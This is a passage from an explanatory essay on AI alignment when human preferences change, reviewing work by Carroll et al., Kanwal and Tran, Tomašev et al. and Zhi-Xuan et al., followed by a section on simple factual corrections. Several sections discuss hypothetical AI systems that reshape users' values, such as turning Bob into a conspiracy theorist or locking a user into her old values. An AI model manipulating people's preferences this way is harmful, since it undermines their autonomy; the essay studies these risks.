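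*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) presents a decision model that does not assume fixed preferences. In the model, θ stands for everything in a person's state of mind that affects her evaluations. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores the step from situation s to situation s′ when the AI takes action a. The AI's action can change θ as well as the situation, so the same step may be good by the reward function she has today and bad by the one she has tomorrow.

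In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob now values seeing them at −100, but the first round turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further round at 100. If doing nothing scores 0, three rounds score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. What the AI should do depends on which of Bob's evaluations count.

| Whose evaluations count | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Shows him conspiracy theories if there are at least three rounds |
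| Bob's at the end | Shows them even if there is only one round |
| Bob's at the start | Does nothing, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
| Those of one state of mind, picked in advance | Depends on which one somebody picks |
| Those of every possible state of mind | Does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in the fourth row. They don't object to it if someone picks a reward function that leads to good behaviour, but their model doesn't determine which one that is. For example, Bob's numbers would also fit a story in which the AI gives him piano lessons, which he hates at first and comes to love, and most people would think that influence is good for him.

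Even with a fixed reward function, the AI may change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit, in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. If an AI serves that ambition, he becomes a poet, finds that he dislikes the life, and values every further day of it at −10, even though the AI is still doing what the original Derek wanted.

The rule in the last row allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, with possible states of mind in place of possible choices, and it leaves as much undecided. For Bob it permits only inaction. It also assumes that inaction is possible and neutral, an assumption that fails for the cafeteria's manager. Carroll and colleagues examine eight rules in all and find that each either risks bad influence or is too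 cautious. They are still hopeful that AI can learn to help acceptably, because people manage to help one another without a theory of whose preferences count.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also think the unanimous rule is too conservative. They would let an AI influence people's preferences within limits. One limit restricts the total conflict over time between the layers of a person's preferences, such as her present urges and her long-term values. Another restricts how much her final self would want to revise what happened.

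Neither limit is enough alone. Someone who longs to write a novel but watches television every evening would have no inner conflict if the AI talked her out of writing. Bob would have no regrets as a convinced conspiracy theorist. Kanwal and Tran therefore want further limits on manipulation and false belief. They present the scheme as a mathematical sketch, and someone still has to make a value judgement about how strict each limit should be.

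Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examined the opposite danger, that an AI assistant may hold people to their old values. In their model, the assistant's picture of a user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards her current values at each step. She in turn moves a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture, and a fraction w towards the values that best suit her surroundings. If those ideal values drift at a steady speed v and we ignore the influence of other people, she ends up behind them by

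(α + λ)v / (λw).

With λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, the gap is 0.04 if the assistant has no influence (α = 0). It doubles to 0.08 if α is 0.1, and reaches 0.2 if α is 0.4. An assistant that updates its picture faster does less harm. With α at 0.4, raising λ to 0.5 reduces the gap from 0.2 to about 0.07.

These numbers come from assumptions, not observations of users. The model also assumes that people do better the closer their values are to what their surroundings reward. By that measure, someone who resists an unjust society would be badly adapted, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be morally necessary. Still, the model shows how assuming a fixed utility function could become partly self-fulfilling. If an assistant keeps acting on a woman's old values and she relies on it heavily, her values may change less than they otherwise would.

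In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that preferences should no longer be the main target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and may be unable to put all those values on a single scale. They also point out that expected utility theory places no limits on which preferences are acceptable. They would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards.

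This approach no longer requires a complete and permanent utility function, and it would probably handle Bob better than the other rules, since a good assistant doesn't turn people into conspiracy theorists. But someone in a role, such as a doctor advising on a risky operation, still needs to know what the other person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks, where people are willing to weigh their values against one another. For other cases, they suggest representing a person's utility as a range instead of a single number, or using a ranking that leaves some options uncompared.

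### Short factual corrections

The best defence of the simple calculation is that many corrections depend on almost none of its assumptions. Fred's correction depends only on his preference for a diamond over an empty box. It doesn't matter how he discounts the future or whether he can add up the values of his possessions. He will want the same box tomorrow, and learning where the diamond is won't change what he cares about. Even if he finds the diamond gaudy, he is unlikely to wish he had been given an empty box.

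This defence also covers some choices involving risk. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and has misread the odds in a holiday raffle.

| Raffle | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Second | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Third | 60% | 0% | 40% |

The first raffle gives the traveller a better chance of Cardiff than the second, and a better chance of going somewhere at least as good as Bangkok (80% against 70%). It therefore has the higher expected utility for every utility function that ranks the cities in her order. It also ranks higher under Buchak's theory, whatever her attitude to risk, because that theory depends on the same chances. If she chose the second raffle by mistake, we can correct her without measuring her utilities.

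We can't do this for the first and third raffles. The third gives her a better chance of Cardiff but only a 60% chance of avoiding Amsterdam. If Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, an expected utility maximizer should prefer the first raffle only if Bangkok's utility is above one third. So we need to know Bangkok's utility to her, which brings back the problems of measurement.

We also can't always tell beforehand whether a correction is short. "You and your sweetheart are incompatible" sounds like a plain fact, but the woman may not believe it, and coming to believe it may change what she wants from a marriage. Yudkowsky's test for human helpers, whether the person would readily agree, is useful here because we can usually apply it by telling her.

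Arbital's example of a simple extrapolation is a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you expect he would ask for it if he could see inside. Even this extrapolates slightly further than Fred's case, since your friend never said that lemonade was his second choice. He may prefer water, or nothing, and asking him takes only a few seconds.
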